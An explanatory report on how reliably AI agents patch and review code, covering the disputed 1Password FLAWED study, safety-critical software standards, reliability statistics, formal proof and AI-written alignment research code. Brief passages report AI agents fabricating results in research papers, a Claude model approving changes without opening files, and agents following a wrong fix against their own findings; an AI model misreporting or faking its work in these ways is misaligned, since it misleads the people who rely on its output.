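The Open Source Security Foundation draws on PatchBench in its advice to developers. Wheeler warns them not to assume that AI can correctly fix every vulnerability, and compares AI systems to junior developers. AI systems are especially good at fixing one line or a few neighbouring lines once told what to fix, and weakest when a repair is complex or depends on knowledge of the particular project.

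In its October announcement of the guide, OpenSSF (2026) advises developers never to trust AI patches blindly and always to require automated tests and review by another person before merging. Team Atlanta's results support requiring both, since 20% to 40% of the patches that passed its automatic checks were wrong. But reviewing a patch can require most of the work of writing the correct fix. To recognise that mruby's patch was in the wrong place, for example, a reviewer would have to understand how the compiler and the virtual machine share out arguments.

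OpenAI gives similar instructions for its security tool in Codex. The agent should confirm the problem, make the smallest safe change, add tests for it, and verify that the problem no longer occurs. Users should tell the agent which rule the program should follow, and the agent should ask if it doesn't know. In the PHP case, that rule would have been that `range()` accepts a mix of numbers and text.

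The foundation also recommends turning every repaired vulnerability into a permanent test, a static analyser rule or a fuzzing target, so that the flaw can't return unnoticed.

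## A disputed measurement: 1Password's study of AI patches

Wheeler warns that it is hard to tell how good AI is at repairing vulnerabilities, and cites two figures from one experiment. In August 2026, the password-manager company 1Password reported that only 26% of its AI-written patches were clean fixes. In September, the security consultancy Trail of Bits reanalysed about half of the patches and found that 86% blocked the attack they were meant to stop.

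### Six flaws and 6,480 attempts

The study, known as FLAWED ("Fix-Like Artifacts With Embedded Defects"), was the first from 1Password's new research unit. Mierczuk and colleagues chose six severe vulnerabilities in open-source software, including the Linux kernel, Chrome and the mail server Exim. Each official fix had changed several files, functions or paths through the code. All six vulnerabilities became public between 26 March and 12 May 2026, so the models were unlikely to have seen the fixes in training.

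GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 each tried to repair every flaw under 27 sets of conditions. Nine prompts differed in style, in detail and in whether their information was correct. Three environments determined how the agent could work. In one, it wrote a patch without building or running anything. In another, it could check its patch with a supplied validator and revise it, and in the third it could explore freely. With 20 attempts under each set of conditions, the total was:

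2 models × 6 flaws × 9 prompts × 3 environments × 20 attempts = 6,480

The researchers excluded 400 attempts in which the agent had searched for the official fix. Both models then graded each of the remaining 6,080 patches, and the published rates are averages of their grades.

| Outcome | Share of patches |
|---|---|
| Flaw fixed, with no harmful side effects | 26.0% |
| Flaw fixed, but other behaviour wrongly changed | 20.1% |
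| Flaw fixed, but a new vulnerability added | about 2.4% |
| Flaw not fixed | about 49.4% |
| Flaw not fixed, and a new vulnerability added | about 2.1% |

The last three rows make up the 53.9% that 1Password counted as failures. Their separate values are calculated from totals in Yamashita's (2026) summary of the paper for the Japanese news site ITmedia. Most of these patches failed because they left the original flaw in place, as 51.5% of all patches did. A new flaw appeared in 4.5% of all patches.

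Some of the successful patches were weak too. According to 1Password's *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026), more than a third of the patches in the top two rows blocked the route to the dangerous code but left that code in place. In Spring AI, a library for building AI applications, attackers could get their text into an evaluator that runs whatever it receives. Both models often neutralised particular characters in the text instead of switching to a restricted evaluator, which would have been safer.

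### How the conditions affected the result

In *1Password's AI patching benchmark is misleading*, published on 15 September, Trail of Bits argued that the 26% figure is weak evidence about ordinary patching work. The firm has a stake in the question because it and OpenAI run Patch the Planet, a project in which engineers direct agents to write security patches for open-source software, and the FLAWED paper had criticised the project's work.

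One complaint is that the researchers picked difficult flaws, and their paper says openly that they did. The clean-fix rate ranged from 3% to 60% across the six flaws, and Trail of Bits calculates that the average has a standard error of about nine percentage points. Another six flaws of similar difficulty could easily have produced an average of 17% or 35%.

Some descriptions of the result omit that the flaws were complex. The 1Password research unit's own page, *Closing the gap between assumption and reality*, gives 54% as the failure rate of "AI-generated patches", and CyberScoop's headline was *More than half of AI-generated patches are broken*. In October, after the criticism had appeared, Bressers (2026) still titled a podcast interview with one of the researchers *Half of the AI patches don't work with Keith Hoodlet*.

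Trail of Bits also objects that two of the nine prompts, accounting for 22% of the data, told the agent to apply the wrong fix. 1Password reports that 31% of patches were clean when the agents received only correct information, compared with 15% when the information about the cause or the fix was wrong. Removing the bad advice therefore raises the headline figure by only about five points.

Bad advice is also a realistic problem, since a bug report or another AI system can misdiagnose a flaw. Yamashita reports that 24.7% of patches were clean when the prompt suggested no fix, but only 7.4% were clean when it suggested a plausible wrong one. In some cases, the agent followed the prompt even though its own investigation had contradicted it. This result is useful on its own, but the average obscures it and depends on how many misleading prompts the researchers chose to write.

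A stronger objection is that the ban on testing applied to 36% of the analysed patches, whereas developers normally let coding agents build and run the program. Trail of Bits also points out that agents given a proof-of-concept exploit were told to stop once their patch defeated it. The graders then looked for other ways to reach the flaw, so an agent could fail despite following its instructions.

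Both models also ran at their default reasoning settings, medium for GPT-5.5 and high for Opus 4.8. Higher settings might have helped, but neither 1Password nor Trail of Bits tested them.

### Why 26% and 86% don't contradict each other

To get its 86%, Trail of Bits kept only the attempts in which the agent could run code and had not been told to apply the wrong fix. That left 3,067 patches, of which 2,634 blocked the supplied exploit. The firm had therefore changed both the conditions and the definition of success:

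| | 26% | 86% |
|---|---|---|
| Patches counted | All 6,080 | 3,067 written under better conditions |
| Requirement | Flaw fully fixed, with no harmful side effects | Supplied exploit no longer works |
| Judged by | Two AI models | Recorded test results |

Trail of Bits doesn't give the clean-fix rate for its 3,067 patches, which would have shown how much the conditions mattered, but the published numbers put that rate at 52% at most. The 26.0% amounts to about 1,581 clean fixes, and the maximum assumes that all of them were among the 3,067. If the AI grades are right, at least a third of the group blocked the exploit without being a clean fix, so better conditions alone can't account for the whole gap between 26% and 86%.

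Trail of Bits acknowledges that blocking one exploit doesn't prove a repair is complete, and Wheeler calls the 86% figure far too generous. Stricter checks produced a similar gap on PatchBench, lowering the best agent's score from 97% to 59%.

Both figures come from the same six difficult flaws, so neither is a general success rate. Team Atlanta's agents correctly repaired 57% to 71% of the more varied flaws from the AI Cyber Challenge, though they had up to three attempts at each. A software team that wants to know how well AI would repair its code would need to test the AI on a sample of vulnerabilities from that code, including the easy ones.

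### How reliable were the grades?

Davi Ottenheimer's *Disinformation Pushed by 1Password* (2026), on the blog flyingpenguin, criticizes how the patches were graded. The models under test graded their own and each other's patches, so they could have missed the same mistakes when grading that they had made when writing the patches. According to the August paper, the grades matched the researchers' review in only 65.9% of the cases they checked.

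Ottenheimer describes this as being wrong one time in three, which is a little harsh. The 65.9% figure counts only agreement on all five outcomes, so a grader that noticed the flaw was fixed but overlooked a side effect counts as wrong. Trail of Bits notes that agreement was 87.7% on whether the original flaw was fixed. It was 70.5% on whether the patch had introduced new bugs. The 65.9% figure also describes models grading their own patches, whereas the published rates average both models' grades. Mistakes in opposite directions partly cancel out. If the graders failed 100 good patches and passed 100 bad ones, the overall rate would still be correct.

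The mistakes in the Linux grades did not cancel out. The maintainers' fix for the Linux flaw contained an off-by-one error, which they corrected in their next change, but the researchers gave the graders the faulty version as the reference answer. Ottenheimer reports that 248 of 783 patches repeated the error and that the graders caught it in only 24. The researchers had found the problem themselves by comparing the code with the corrected fix, and they described it late in the paper.

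The graders reported new vulnerabilities in 4.5% of all patches, or about 274. Adding the 224 they missed gives a rough corrected rate of 8%. If they marked all 224 as clean fixes, the true clean-fix rate would be about 22%, not 26%.

The grades for Chrome patches erred in the same direction. Many patches used the right general design but moved the flaw into another function instead of removing it, and the graders passed many of them as clean. Trail of Bits found the opposite mistake in the grades for ActiveMQ, a messaging program, where 8% of the verdicts penalised a change in behaviour that the fix was supposed to make. ActiveMQ was one of six targets, so correcting those verdicts would raise the overall rate by little more than one percentage point.

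The known grading errors therefore made the models look better on balance, while the restrictive conditions made them look worse. Ottenheimer's evidence is a good reason to distrust the 26%, but not a reason to think the models did better.

The charge of disinformation is harder to support. The researchers disclosed the grading errors and released the patches for others to check. But they led with a figure they knew was unreliable, and according to Ottenheimer, the August blog post mentioned neither the 65.9% nor the errors in the Linux and Chrome grades.

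### The missing comparison with people

FLAWED didn't test how well human developers repair the same six flaws, but Trail of Bits has some related evidence from its consulting work. Between 2024 and 2026, its clients submitted first fixes for 2,265 vulnerabilities, and 283 of those fixes (12.5%) didn't fully resolve the problem. The clients maintained the software, had a detailed report of each flaw, and knew that someone would check their work.

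The nearest equivalent in FLAWED is the 51.5% of patches that left the original flaw in place, not the 74% that fell short of a clean fix. But the clients had an ordinary mix of vulnerabilities, and some may have used AI to write their fixes. Trail of Bits says a direct comparison would need the same tasks and working conditions.

People make some of the same mistakes. FLAWED's case study examined a Patch the Planet repair to freenginx, a web server. The agent's patch left one vulnerable path open and added a new crash, as Trail of Bits concedes. The maintainer wrote a separate fix that covered all the vulnerable paths but introduced the same crash. Ottenheimer counts this fix together with the faulty Linux fix and puts the human record at "zero for two". But both cases came to attention because something went wrong, so they can't show how often human fixes fail.

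The rest of Patch the Planet's record shows how AI patches fare when engineers direct and check the work. By 14 September, maintainers had decided on 186 of its pull requests, merging 126 and closing 60. In 91 of the merged requests, they accepted the security fix without asking for any security-related revision. They closed most of the 60 because other work had replaced them, and explicitly rejected only four on technical grounds. Trail of Bits looked through later changes to the same projects and found at least 15 bugs that its patches had introduced, but no exploitable vulnerabilities.

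### Earlier research that the paper left out

In *FLAWED's Flaws and What This Means for Industry Research*, Hussain (2026) objects to the paper's claim that "very little prior work" existed in its area. Hussain, who used to work at Trail of Bits, counts only 19 citations in the paper, most of them to corporate blog posts. The paper also calls comments from three people in the industry "peer review."

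The criticism about prior work is justified. More than a year earlier, Meta (2025) had published AutoPatchBench, a test of AI repairs for flaws found by fuzzing, and the announcement describes still earlier work at Google. Al-Maamari (2026), in *Why LLMs Fail*, had examined 319 AI patches for 64 Java vulnerabilities and found 24.8% fully correct. FLAWED's introduction says its hypothesis was based on research from the past year. The researchers may have meant that few studies had used flaws this new and complex, which would be easier to defend.

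These omissions don't change the 26% figure. Hussain also cites a paper on common pitfalls in security research with language models, and argues that reading it would have improved the study.

### What 1Password changed

1Password issued a revised paper on 26 October. Its title now specifies "Complex, Novel Vulnerabilities", while the original title referred to frontier models' patches in general. The company also retitled its blog post, whose opening paragraph now describes the initial information as "of mixed correctness". Hoodlet, one of the three original authors, did not take part in the update.

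In its reply to critics, 1Password says it meant to imitate plausible constraints on developers, such as default settings, limited budgets and mistaken bug reports. It accepts that these constraints may have limited the agents, and suggests studying whether stronger checks would change the results. The revised post doesn't mention how often the AI graders disagreed with people.

The headline result is the same in both versions. Tarre (2026), in *AI patches fail to fix flaws, 1Password study finds*, had already reported the 26.0% and 53.9% in August. The other figures come from different places:

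| Figure | What it measures | Version |
|---|---|---|
| 26.0%, 20.1%, 53.9% | Clean fixes, fixes with side effects, failures | August and October |
| 31% and 15% | Clean fixes with correct and incorrect information | Revised blog post |
| 24.7% and 7.4% | Clean fixes with no suggested fix and with a wrong one | Revised paper |
| 65.0% and 15.2% | "Fix rate" with correct and wrong guidance | August paper, quoted by Ottenheimer |
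| 65.9% | Agreement between AI grades and human review | August paper |
| 86% | Supplied exploit blocked, under better conditions | Trail of Bits' analysis of the original data |

The 65.0% and 31% figures can't both be clean-fix rates for the same set of prompts. The higher figure may include fixes with side effects or cover only some of the prompts.

The stated hypothesis also differs. In the August paper, Mierczuk and colleagues wrote that they had expected more than 30% of patches to fail or add a vulnerability. The revised post says they had expected more than 67% to be clean fixes. Both predictions could be true only if the failure rate was between 30% and 33%. The change makes the result look more surprising, because 53.9% is consistent with the August prediction, while 26% is far below the 67% predicted in the revised post.

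## Deciding whether to delegate safety-critical software

Most of the patches in these tests were for servers, browsers and code libraries, whose developers can release another fix the next day if the first one is wrong. A faulty patch to safety-critical software, such as the programs that control an aircraft, a car's brakes or an insulin pump, could kill or seriously injure people before developers can correct it.

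Industries that build safety-critical software follow standards that predate AI coding tools. In aviation, the main one is DO-178C. Developers assign each program a level based on how bad a failure would be, with A the most critical. They must satisfy every objective listed for that level and keep the evidence. In *AMC 20-115D* (2017), the EU's aviation safety agency (EASA) accepts DO-178C as one way, but not the only way, to meet its rules.

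Under ISO 26262, carmakers rate each hazard by how severe the harm would be, how often the situation arises and how well the driver could control it, according to *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026). The rating determines how rigorous and independent the checks must be. Developers must also justify their confidence in their software tools.

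IEC 61508, a standard for industrial equipment, sets a maximum failure rate for each of its four safety integrity levels. *Some Practical Issues in Statistically Evaluating Critical Software* (Ladkin, 2015) points out that these rates apply to a complete safety function, including its hardware, not to the software alone. For medical devices, *How to Get Your AI-Generated, Vibe-Coded Medical Device FDA-Cleared* (Innolitics, 2026) lists three standards: IEC 62304 on the software life cycle, ISO 14971 on risk management and ISO 13485 on quality management.

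### Tools that people check and tools that people trust

Engineers on these projects already use imperfect tools. In aviation, some tools must be qualified, which means showing that they are dependable enough for their results to count as evidence. DO-330, a companion to DO-178C, covers this process. The Forum for Aeronautical Software's *Tool Qualification Impacts* (2020), an explanatory paper without official status, says a tool needs qualification if developers use it to drop, shorten or automate a required step and nobody verifies its output. A compiler typically needs no qualification, even though its mistakes could end up in an aircraft, because developers test the compiled program.

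For an AI agent, the answer would depend on the job:

| What the agent does | What people still do | Qualification |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews code as an extra | Every required check | None |
| Writes or repairs code | Verify the code independently, as the standard requires | None |
| Replaces a required review | Nothing that repeats the review | Usually the lowest level, with 14 objectives |
| Writes or repairs level A code | Accept the code without verifying it | The highest level, with 76 objectives |

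An agent that only audits code can miss a fault but can't add one, so it faces far fewer requirements than an agent that edits code. At the lowest level of requirements, developers don't need evidence about how the tool was made, so a language model's opaque training wouldn't rule it out as a reviewer.

Other requirements would be harder for AI models to meet. *ESBMC* (2026), a survey of a program-verification tool, lists what the tool's developers would have to provide before aviation projects could rely on it: a document stating what the tool does and where its coverage ends, a plan for verifying it, a process for handling anomalies, and strict control over which version people use. Each release that changes the tool's abilities might need qualifying again. AI companies replace their models every few months, and the same model can report different faults on different runs. A model's coverage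 is also hard to describe. At Airbnb, Claude Opus 4.7 approved some tiny changes without opening a file, and nobody could have predicted that from a list of the flaws it can recognise.

### What regulators have said about AI tools

EASA (2026) applied the same distinction to AI in a paper for a September conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities. AI tools may not need qualification if someone fully and independently verifies their output. If an organisation relies on the output in safety-related work without that check, it should qualify the tool to a level that matches the risk. The agency also warns that "simply placing a human 'in the loop' is not enough", because the person needs training, clear responsibility and a workable way to intervene. The paper covers AI tools in general and doesn't mention coding agents by name.

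The FDA, which regulates medical devices in the US, published *Computer Software Assurance for Production and Quality Management System Software* (2026) in February. The guidance covers software, including AI tools, that manufacturers use in production and quality control, such as a program that inspects insulin pumps in the factory, but not the software inside the pump. It isn't binding, and it repeats the agency's earlier advice that testing alone is often insufficient. The FDA has separately asked for comments on devices that contain generative AI, which may have too many possible inputs for traditional testing, according to RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* (2026). Testing those devices is a different problem from testing ordinary device software that an AI wrote.

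More specific rules are being drafted. ELISA's *Facilitated feedback and discussion and comparison of markets views* (2026), slides from a June workshop on Linux in safety-critical systems, mentions a draft standard, ISO 22440, with an appendix on classifying and qualifying AI tools. An aviation standard, ED-324/ARP6983, was due by the end of the year, but *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (Tan, 2026) still described it as a draft in October. It covers the development of machine-learning components, so it may not settle how to treat an agent that writes conventional code.

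Another presentation at the workshop, ELISA's *Introduction AI based tooling* (2026), concludes that people must stay in the loop until the qualification standard changes. It raises the question of whether anyone can estimate how many faults an AI tool will miss, and says that probabilistic output is poorly suited to a process built around predictable tools. In the space industry, Critical Software presented an AI repair tool at a European Space Agency conference in 2025. *Automated AI-Driven Code Repair* (Fonseca, Nunes and Silva, 2025) describes the tool as an exploratory prototype that is not used in production and not assumed to comply with the standards.

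### Three billion hours without a failure

Two 1993 papers showed why a company cannot qualify the most critical software by testing the finished product until it is clearly safe. One of them, Littlewood and Strigini's *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, quotes the best-known target, fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation in a civil airliner. The target formally excluded software faults, but Littlewood and Strigini argue that software should not be exempt if engineers quantify every other risk. The target is less extreme than it sounds, because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

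Suppose a program fails at a constant rate of λ times per hour. The chance that it runs for T hours without failing is:

P(no failure in T hours) = e^(−λT)

To be 95% confident that a program's failure rate is below λ per hour, a tester has to run it without failure for so long that a program with rate λ would have only a 5% chance of doing the same. The chance that such a program runs for T hours without failing is e^(−λT), and setting this to 0.05 gives T ≈ 3/λ. For a rate of one failure per billion hours, T is three billion hours, which is about 340,000 years on one machine or 34 years on 10,000 machines. If the program fails even once during the test, even this much testing is not enough.

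The 1993 papers contain different figures because they ask for different things:

| Source | What the test would provide | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| Ladkin | 95% confidence that the failure rate is below one in a billion hours | 3 billion |
| Littlewood and Strigini | An even chance of running for another billion hours | 1 billion |
| Butler and Finelli | One failure, on average, if a ten-hour flight has a one-in-a-billion chance of failure | 10 billion |

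The middle figure comes from a formula for an observer who starts with no opinion about the program. After t₀ hours without a failure, the chance of the program running another t hours without one is t₀ ÷ (t₀ + t), which is one half when the two periods are equal. The last figure, which amounts to more than a million years on one machine, comes from *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, by NASA researchers Butler and Finelli.

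Faster computers help, because a simulator can get through many hours of operation in one. But *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2011) points out that the tester then has to trust the simulator and the program that decides whether each result is correct. The calculation also assumes that the tests have the same mix of inputs as real use and that testers notice every failure. Ladkin describes developers who assured their assessors that a program did not depend on GPS signals. When the assessors switched on a GPS jammer, the program soon stopped working properly, a failure that no amount of testing without a jammer would have revealed.

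### Why a good detection rate isn't enough

A program's failure rate depends on how often its remaining faults cause failures, which a reviewer's detection rate doesn't measure. If an AI reviewer finds 99 of a program's 100 faults, the last one might cause a failure every minute or once in a thousand years.

Littlewood and Strigini cite data from some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused errors only about once in 5,000 years of running. Testers would almost never see such a fault. But 5,000 years is only about 44 million hours, so if the effects were catastrophic, one such fault would make the program fail about 23 times as often as the airliner target allows.

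It is also difficult to show that a detection rate is extremely high. By the same statistics, a tester would need about 3,000 known faults to be 95% confident that a reviewer misses fewer than one in 1,000, and the reviewer would have to find them all. The Airbnb test had only 40 pull requests. Even a perfect score would apply only to faults like those in the test.

A bad fix can also make a program much more dangerous, and Littlewood and Strigini see no limit to the possible increase in risk. They conclude that the only way to regain confidence from testing is to run the repaired program for a long time without a failure from the fix. An agent that changed safety-critical code every week would have to restart that run each time. Bad fixes are a practical concern, because many wrong patches passed the automatic checks in Team Atlanta's experiment.

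Adding a second reviewer doesn't remove the limit either. Butler and Finelli consider separately written versions of a program that each fail once in 100,000 hours. If the failures are independent, two versions will fail together about once in ten billion hours. If the true figure is once in ten million hours, a century of testing would still most likely show no joint failure. The engineers might then wrongly conclude that the versions were independent and believe the system was 1,000 times more reliable than it was. Two AI reviewers with correlated errors could create the same false confidence.

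All of this applies to software that people write and review, too. Aircraft fly with such software because regulators accept evidence that the developers followed a careful process. Littlewood and Strigini have long criticised this approach, since following good practice doesn't show how reliable the result is. In their 1993 paper, they calculate how much a good record should count. If a process has succeeded on all n of its previous projects and nothing else is known about it, the chance that it will succeed on the next is:

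P(next project succeeds) = (n + 1) ÷ (n + 2)

Under Laplace's rule of succession, a process that has succeeded 20 times without a failure has about a 95% chance of succeeding the next time, while a process with no record has a 50% chance. A company that replaces its human reviewers with agents has changed its process, so it can't simply count the old successes. The old record may not be worth much anyway, because few companies have measured how reliable their finished software was.

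### What a mathematical proof can add

Formal verification avoids the need to test every case by producing a machine-checked proof that a program meets its specification, a precise statement of what the program must do. Testing can only show that defects exist, according to Aerospace Testing International, but a proof can show that certain errors, such as division by zero, are absent. Aviation has a supplement on formal methods, DO-333, which EASA also accepts.

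The weather station's function could have this specification, for any array with `count` readable slots:

- If 0 ≤ hour < count, return the temperature in slot `hour`.
- For any other hour, return "no reading".

The original function can't be proved correct because it reads the array when the hour is −3, although the specification requires "no reading". The repaired function can be proved correct in two short steps. If both of its conditions hold, it returns the right slot, and if either fails, it returns "no reading". These two cases cover all of the roughly four billion values a 32-bit hour can have, and the proof doesn't require running the program.

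Machine-checked proof suits AI well because, as Tan notes, a deterministic checker can judge a result regardless of how it was produced. A sound checker will reject every bad proof, however many a model writes. Anthropic and Theorem's work on open-source libraries shows that models can now write proofs on a large scale, but it doesn't show how often a model could write a complete flight-control program and prove that it does everything it should.

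The specification still needs human judgement. Tan distinguishes between a checker's soundness, which means it accepts only what meets the formal specification, and the specification's fidelity to what people want. Suppose the station's sensor breaks at noon and the afternoon slots still contain yesterday's temperatures. The function would return yesterday's reading for 3 p.m., as specified. If the same model writes the specification and the code, it may omit the same requirement from both, and the proof will still succeed.

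A proof also depends on assumptions about the rest of the system. The one above assumes that `count` is correct. If another part of the program passes 24 for an array with only 23 slots, the proved function will read outside the array when someone asks for the last hour. The compiler could also translate the code wrongly, or the processor could have a fault. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out that a proof applies to a formal description of a product and its surroundings, not to the product in the real world.

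Proof-checking software can have bugs as well. Better tools have reduced this risk, but in 2011 Littlewood and Strigini complained that nobody was recording how often "proved" properties turned out to be false. Without that record, a regulator can't easily quantify how much confidence to place in a proof. According to *ESBMC*, safety standards increasingly recognise formal verification, but auditors want a structured argument that the whole system is safe, and a proof can only be part of that argument.

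### The case for delegating

The best argument for using AI to help or replace human reviewers of safety-critical code is that people miss many faults. In the holiday-software experiment, for example, most reviewers overlooked the negative purchase. A similar mistake in an insulin pump, such as accepting a negative dose, could be fatal. An AI reviewer that catches even a few such faults after human review could save lives, and a company could add one under the aviation rules without qualifying it.

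Innolitics goes further and argues that AI can write the device's code. In its view, whether code complies with the rules depends on the evidence around it, whoever wrote it. That evidence includes requirements, a risk analysis, tests and a record linking them. The consultancy helps companies get devices approved, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but its point about evidence is consistent with how the standards work.

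Its example is a hypothetical program, written by an AI for a team of cardiologists, that looks for early heart failure in data from a wearable monitor. Innolitics would document what the program should do, analyse the hazards, replace insecure libraries and add a wrapper. The wrapper rejects badly formed data, handles crashes safely and blocks results outside the expected range.

These safeguards would stop many failures, but not a believable wrong answer. If the program reports a healthy heart for a patient whose heart is failing, the input is valid, nothing crashes and the result is within range. Only tests that include a similar patient could catch the error. Innolitics says the FDA sees the documentation and test evidence but never the code, so the manufacturer has to make sure the evidence accurately describes the code.

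### The case against

Shared errors are one reason for caution. If models from the same family write the code, the tests and the review, a single misunderstanding can pass through every stage. Human teams make shared mistakes too, as Knight and Leveson's students did. But a company can at least choose human reviewers with different training and experience, while it is harder to know how different two models are.

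It may be clear who is responsible for AI-written code. Innolitics says the manufacturer remains responsible for securing code that a language model wrote, and the FAA's *N 1370.51 Generative AI Tools and Services*, a policy for the US aviation agency's own staff, makes employees responsible for what they generate with AI. The harder problem is whether the responsible person can judge what they are approving. Tan points out that a recorded human approval gives someone authority over a decision but doesn't make the decision correct.

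People are also poor at supervising automation that is usually right. Research that Tan cites found that both novices and experts tend to rely on it too much, and that training alone doesn't prevent this. In another study, an AI's explanations made people more likely to accept its recommendations, whether or not they were correct. An agent that writes a fluent justification for each patch could therefore make its mistakes harder to catch.

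Finally, a company could lose its understanding of its own product. Innolitics calls code that no person has read "dark code". Such code may work for years, but when a pump gives someone the wrong dose, an engineer has to find out why, decide whether other patients are in danger and judge whether a proposed fix is safe. Engineers who have never worked with the code will be slower at all three. They would also find it harder to write a good specification, which is the part of formal verification that depends most on them.

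### Adding an AI check or removing a human one

These objections are much stronger against replacing human reviewers than against giving them help. Suppose a program has 100 faults. A person would find 60 of them and an AI would find 70, with 50 in common:

| Arrangement | Faults found |
|---|---|
| Person alone | 60 |
| AI alone | 70 |
| Person and AI working separately | 80 |
| AI first, then a person who adds only 2 faults | 72 |

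Replacing the person with the AI raises the number of faults caught from 60 to 70, but the AI misses ten that the person would have caught. If the AI is good at memory errors and the person knows how diabetics use the pump, those ten could be the most dangerous.

The last row shows a risk of adding AI review to human review. If people start from the AI's review and add little to it, as in Tufano and colleagues' experiment, a company might still require every human review but lose most of its value. Having people finish their own review before seeing the AI's would help preserve that value.

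Tan proposes that engineers make the decision separately for each piece of work, recording whether AI takes part, what evidence they need before accepting its output and what happens if that evidence is missing. He tried this on the structural analysis of part of an aircraft wing, divided into 17 units. An AI wrote the program that generated the part's shape, and it had to pass 23 automatic checks before anyone could use it. Established software did the stress calculations, without AI.

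The AI's program passed all 23 checks at the first attempt, and the calculated stresses looked acceptable. But such calculations divide a part into small pieces, and engineers have to show that the answer stops changing much as the pieces get smaller. The evidence for this fell short of the standard Tan had set in advance, so the stress results went to an engineer to judge instead of passing automatically. Tan, who created the framework, ran this single demonstration and doesn't claim that it shows the workflow is dependable or the wing part safe.

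## Deciding whether to delegate the code of alignment research

Alignment research aims to make AI systems act as people intend, for example by stopping a chatbot from lying to its users. Much of it is programming. Researchers write code to train models on new examples, to run evaluations (sets of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers), and to analyse the numbers inside a model as it works. Wang-Lin and colleagues did this last kind of analysis when they found a signal that tracked whether a model considered code buggy. *Automated AI R&D and AI alignment* points out that many of these tasks are ordinary software and machine-learning engineering.

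A fault in alignment code is more likely to produce a wrong number than to harm someone directly, as a fault in an insulin pump's software can. A company might then rely on that number when it decides whether a model is safe to release.

### How a bug can produce a false result

Suppose a team wants to stop a model from bluffing. It collects 400 questions, half of them about people and places that don't exist. The model should answer the real questions and say "I don't know" to the others. To get more examples, the team words each question in five ways, which gives 2,000. An AI agent then writes the code that sets some of them aside for testing:

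```python
random.shuffle(examples)
train, test = examples[:1600], examples[1600:]
```

The model trains on 1,600 examples, and the team tests it on the other 400. But the shuffle scatters the five versions of each question across both groups. A test question is new to the model only if its four other versions also landed in the test group, which has a chance of about 0.2⁴, or 0.16%. The model has therefore trained on nearly every test question in another wording. Its score rises from 60% before training to 95% afterwards, although it would get only 62% on new questions. Letting test data into the training data is called data leakage.

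All the project's tests pass. They check that the two groups have the right sizes, that no example appears word for word in both, and that the scoring function marks a few sample answers correctly. The team is less likely to question a result of 95% than a temperature of 7,214 degrees, because 95% is what they hoped for. The correct code would divide the 400 questions first and keep all five versions of each question in the same group. A reviewer who reads only the code may not know that the file contains rewordings.

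Real research has had similar faults. *Adversarial Test-Hardening for AI-Written Code* (2026) describes an experiment in which AI critics tried to strengthen the tests for AI-written code. A length limit cut some of their replies short, and the program recorded these as rejected. This mainly affected critics from the same model family as the code's author, so most of the lost work came from one side of the comparison. Automatic checks had caught three earlier silent faults, but they missed this one because it caused no crash or error, only a believable rejection note.

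An evaluation can also contain wrong answers. *SciCode-Verified* (Hu, Deng and colleagues, 2026) found that defects in SciCode, a set of research-level scientific programming problems, explained why the strongest models of 2026 appeared to have stalled at about 60%. On a corrected version, the models' scores on individual steps rose from 45–60% to 84–98%. Recognising 78% of the defects took specialist knowledge of physics or mathematics. The defects made the models look less capable than they were, and errors of the same size in a safety evaluation could make a dangerous model look safe.

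### How much of the work AI already does

By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. An automated Claude reviewer reads proposed changes before they merge. Anthropic looked back at the bugs that its engineers had missed and that had caused incidents on claude.ai, and found that this reviewer would have caught about a third of them.

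OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday by mid-August. The company says it has reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction. However, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention.

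METR spent 11 weeks studying whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively credited AI assistance with about 80% of the acceleration. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on the method. Outsiders can't fully check it because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

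These figures cover AI research in general, not alignment research alone. Both companies say that people still judge which results to trust or pursue.

### Finding errors in research code

A paper may describe one method while its code does something else. *SciCoQA* (Baumgärtner and Gurevych, 2026) tested 22 models on 635 such discrepancies, 92 of them real and the rest synthetic. The best two, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5 Mini, found 46.7% of the real ones. Models had particular trouble with long inputs and with papers that weren't in their training data. The trouble with unfamiliar papers matters most here, because new research is never in the training data.

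Auditors do much better when they can see how the researchers got their results. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (2025) had a language model look for four kinds of mistake in research done by AI systems. It first saw only the finished paper, then the paper with the code and the logs of the work:

| Mistake | Found, paper only | False alarms, paper only | Found, with code and logs | False alarms, with code and logs |
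|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data leakage | 47% | 56% | 83% | 22% |
| Misleading choice of metric | 42% | 44% | 76% | 29% |
| Reporting only the best results | 32% | 25% | 67% | 27% |
| Unsuitable benchmark | 67% | 52% | 87% | 42% |

The false-alarm columns give the share of sound projects that the auditor flagged. With only the paper, the auditor flagged a larger share of sound projects than of projects with leakage. Access to the code and logs raised its detection rate to 83%, but if 5 of 100 projects had leakage, only one in six of its warnings would be correct.

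Human-style peer review has the same weakness if reviewers see only the paper. In *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026), papers written by three coding agents all scored lower when the review also covered the code and logs. The problems included fabricated results, too few experiments, and experiments that didn't match the plan.

An author's assurances can also influence an AI auditor. *Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference* (2026) compared audits where agents saw the authors' completed checklists with audits where the checklists were blank. The answers affected which code the agents inspected or ran. If the agent that wrote the bluffing experiment had declared that its training and test data were separate, an auditor might not have checked whether they were.

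Another way to check research is to repeat it. Models score nearly perfectly on CORE-Bench, which tests whether they can rerun a paper's code and get the same results. But rerunning the code for the bluffing experiment would produce 95% again. A researcher who rebuilt the experiment from its description might split the data correctly and get 62%.

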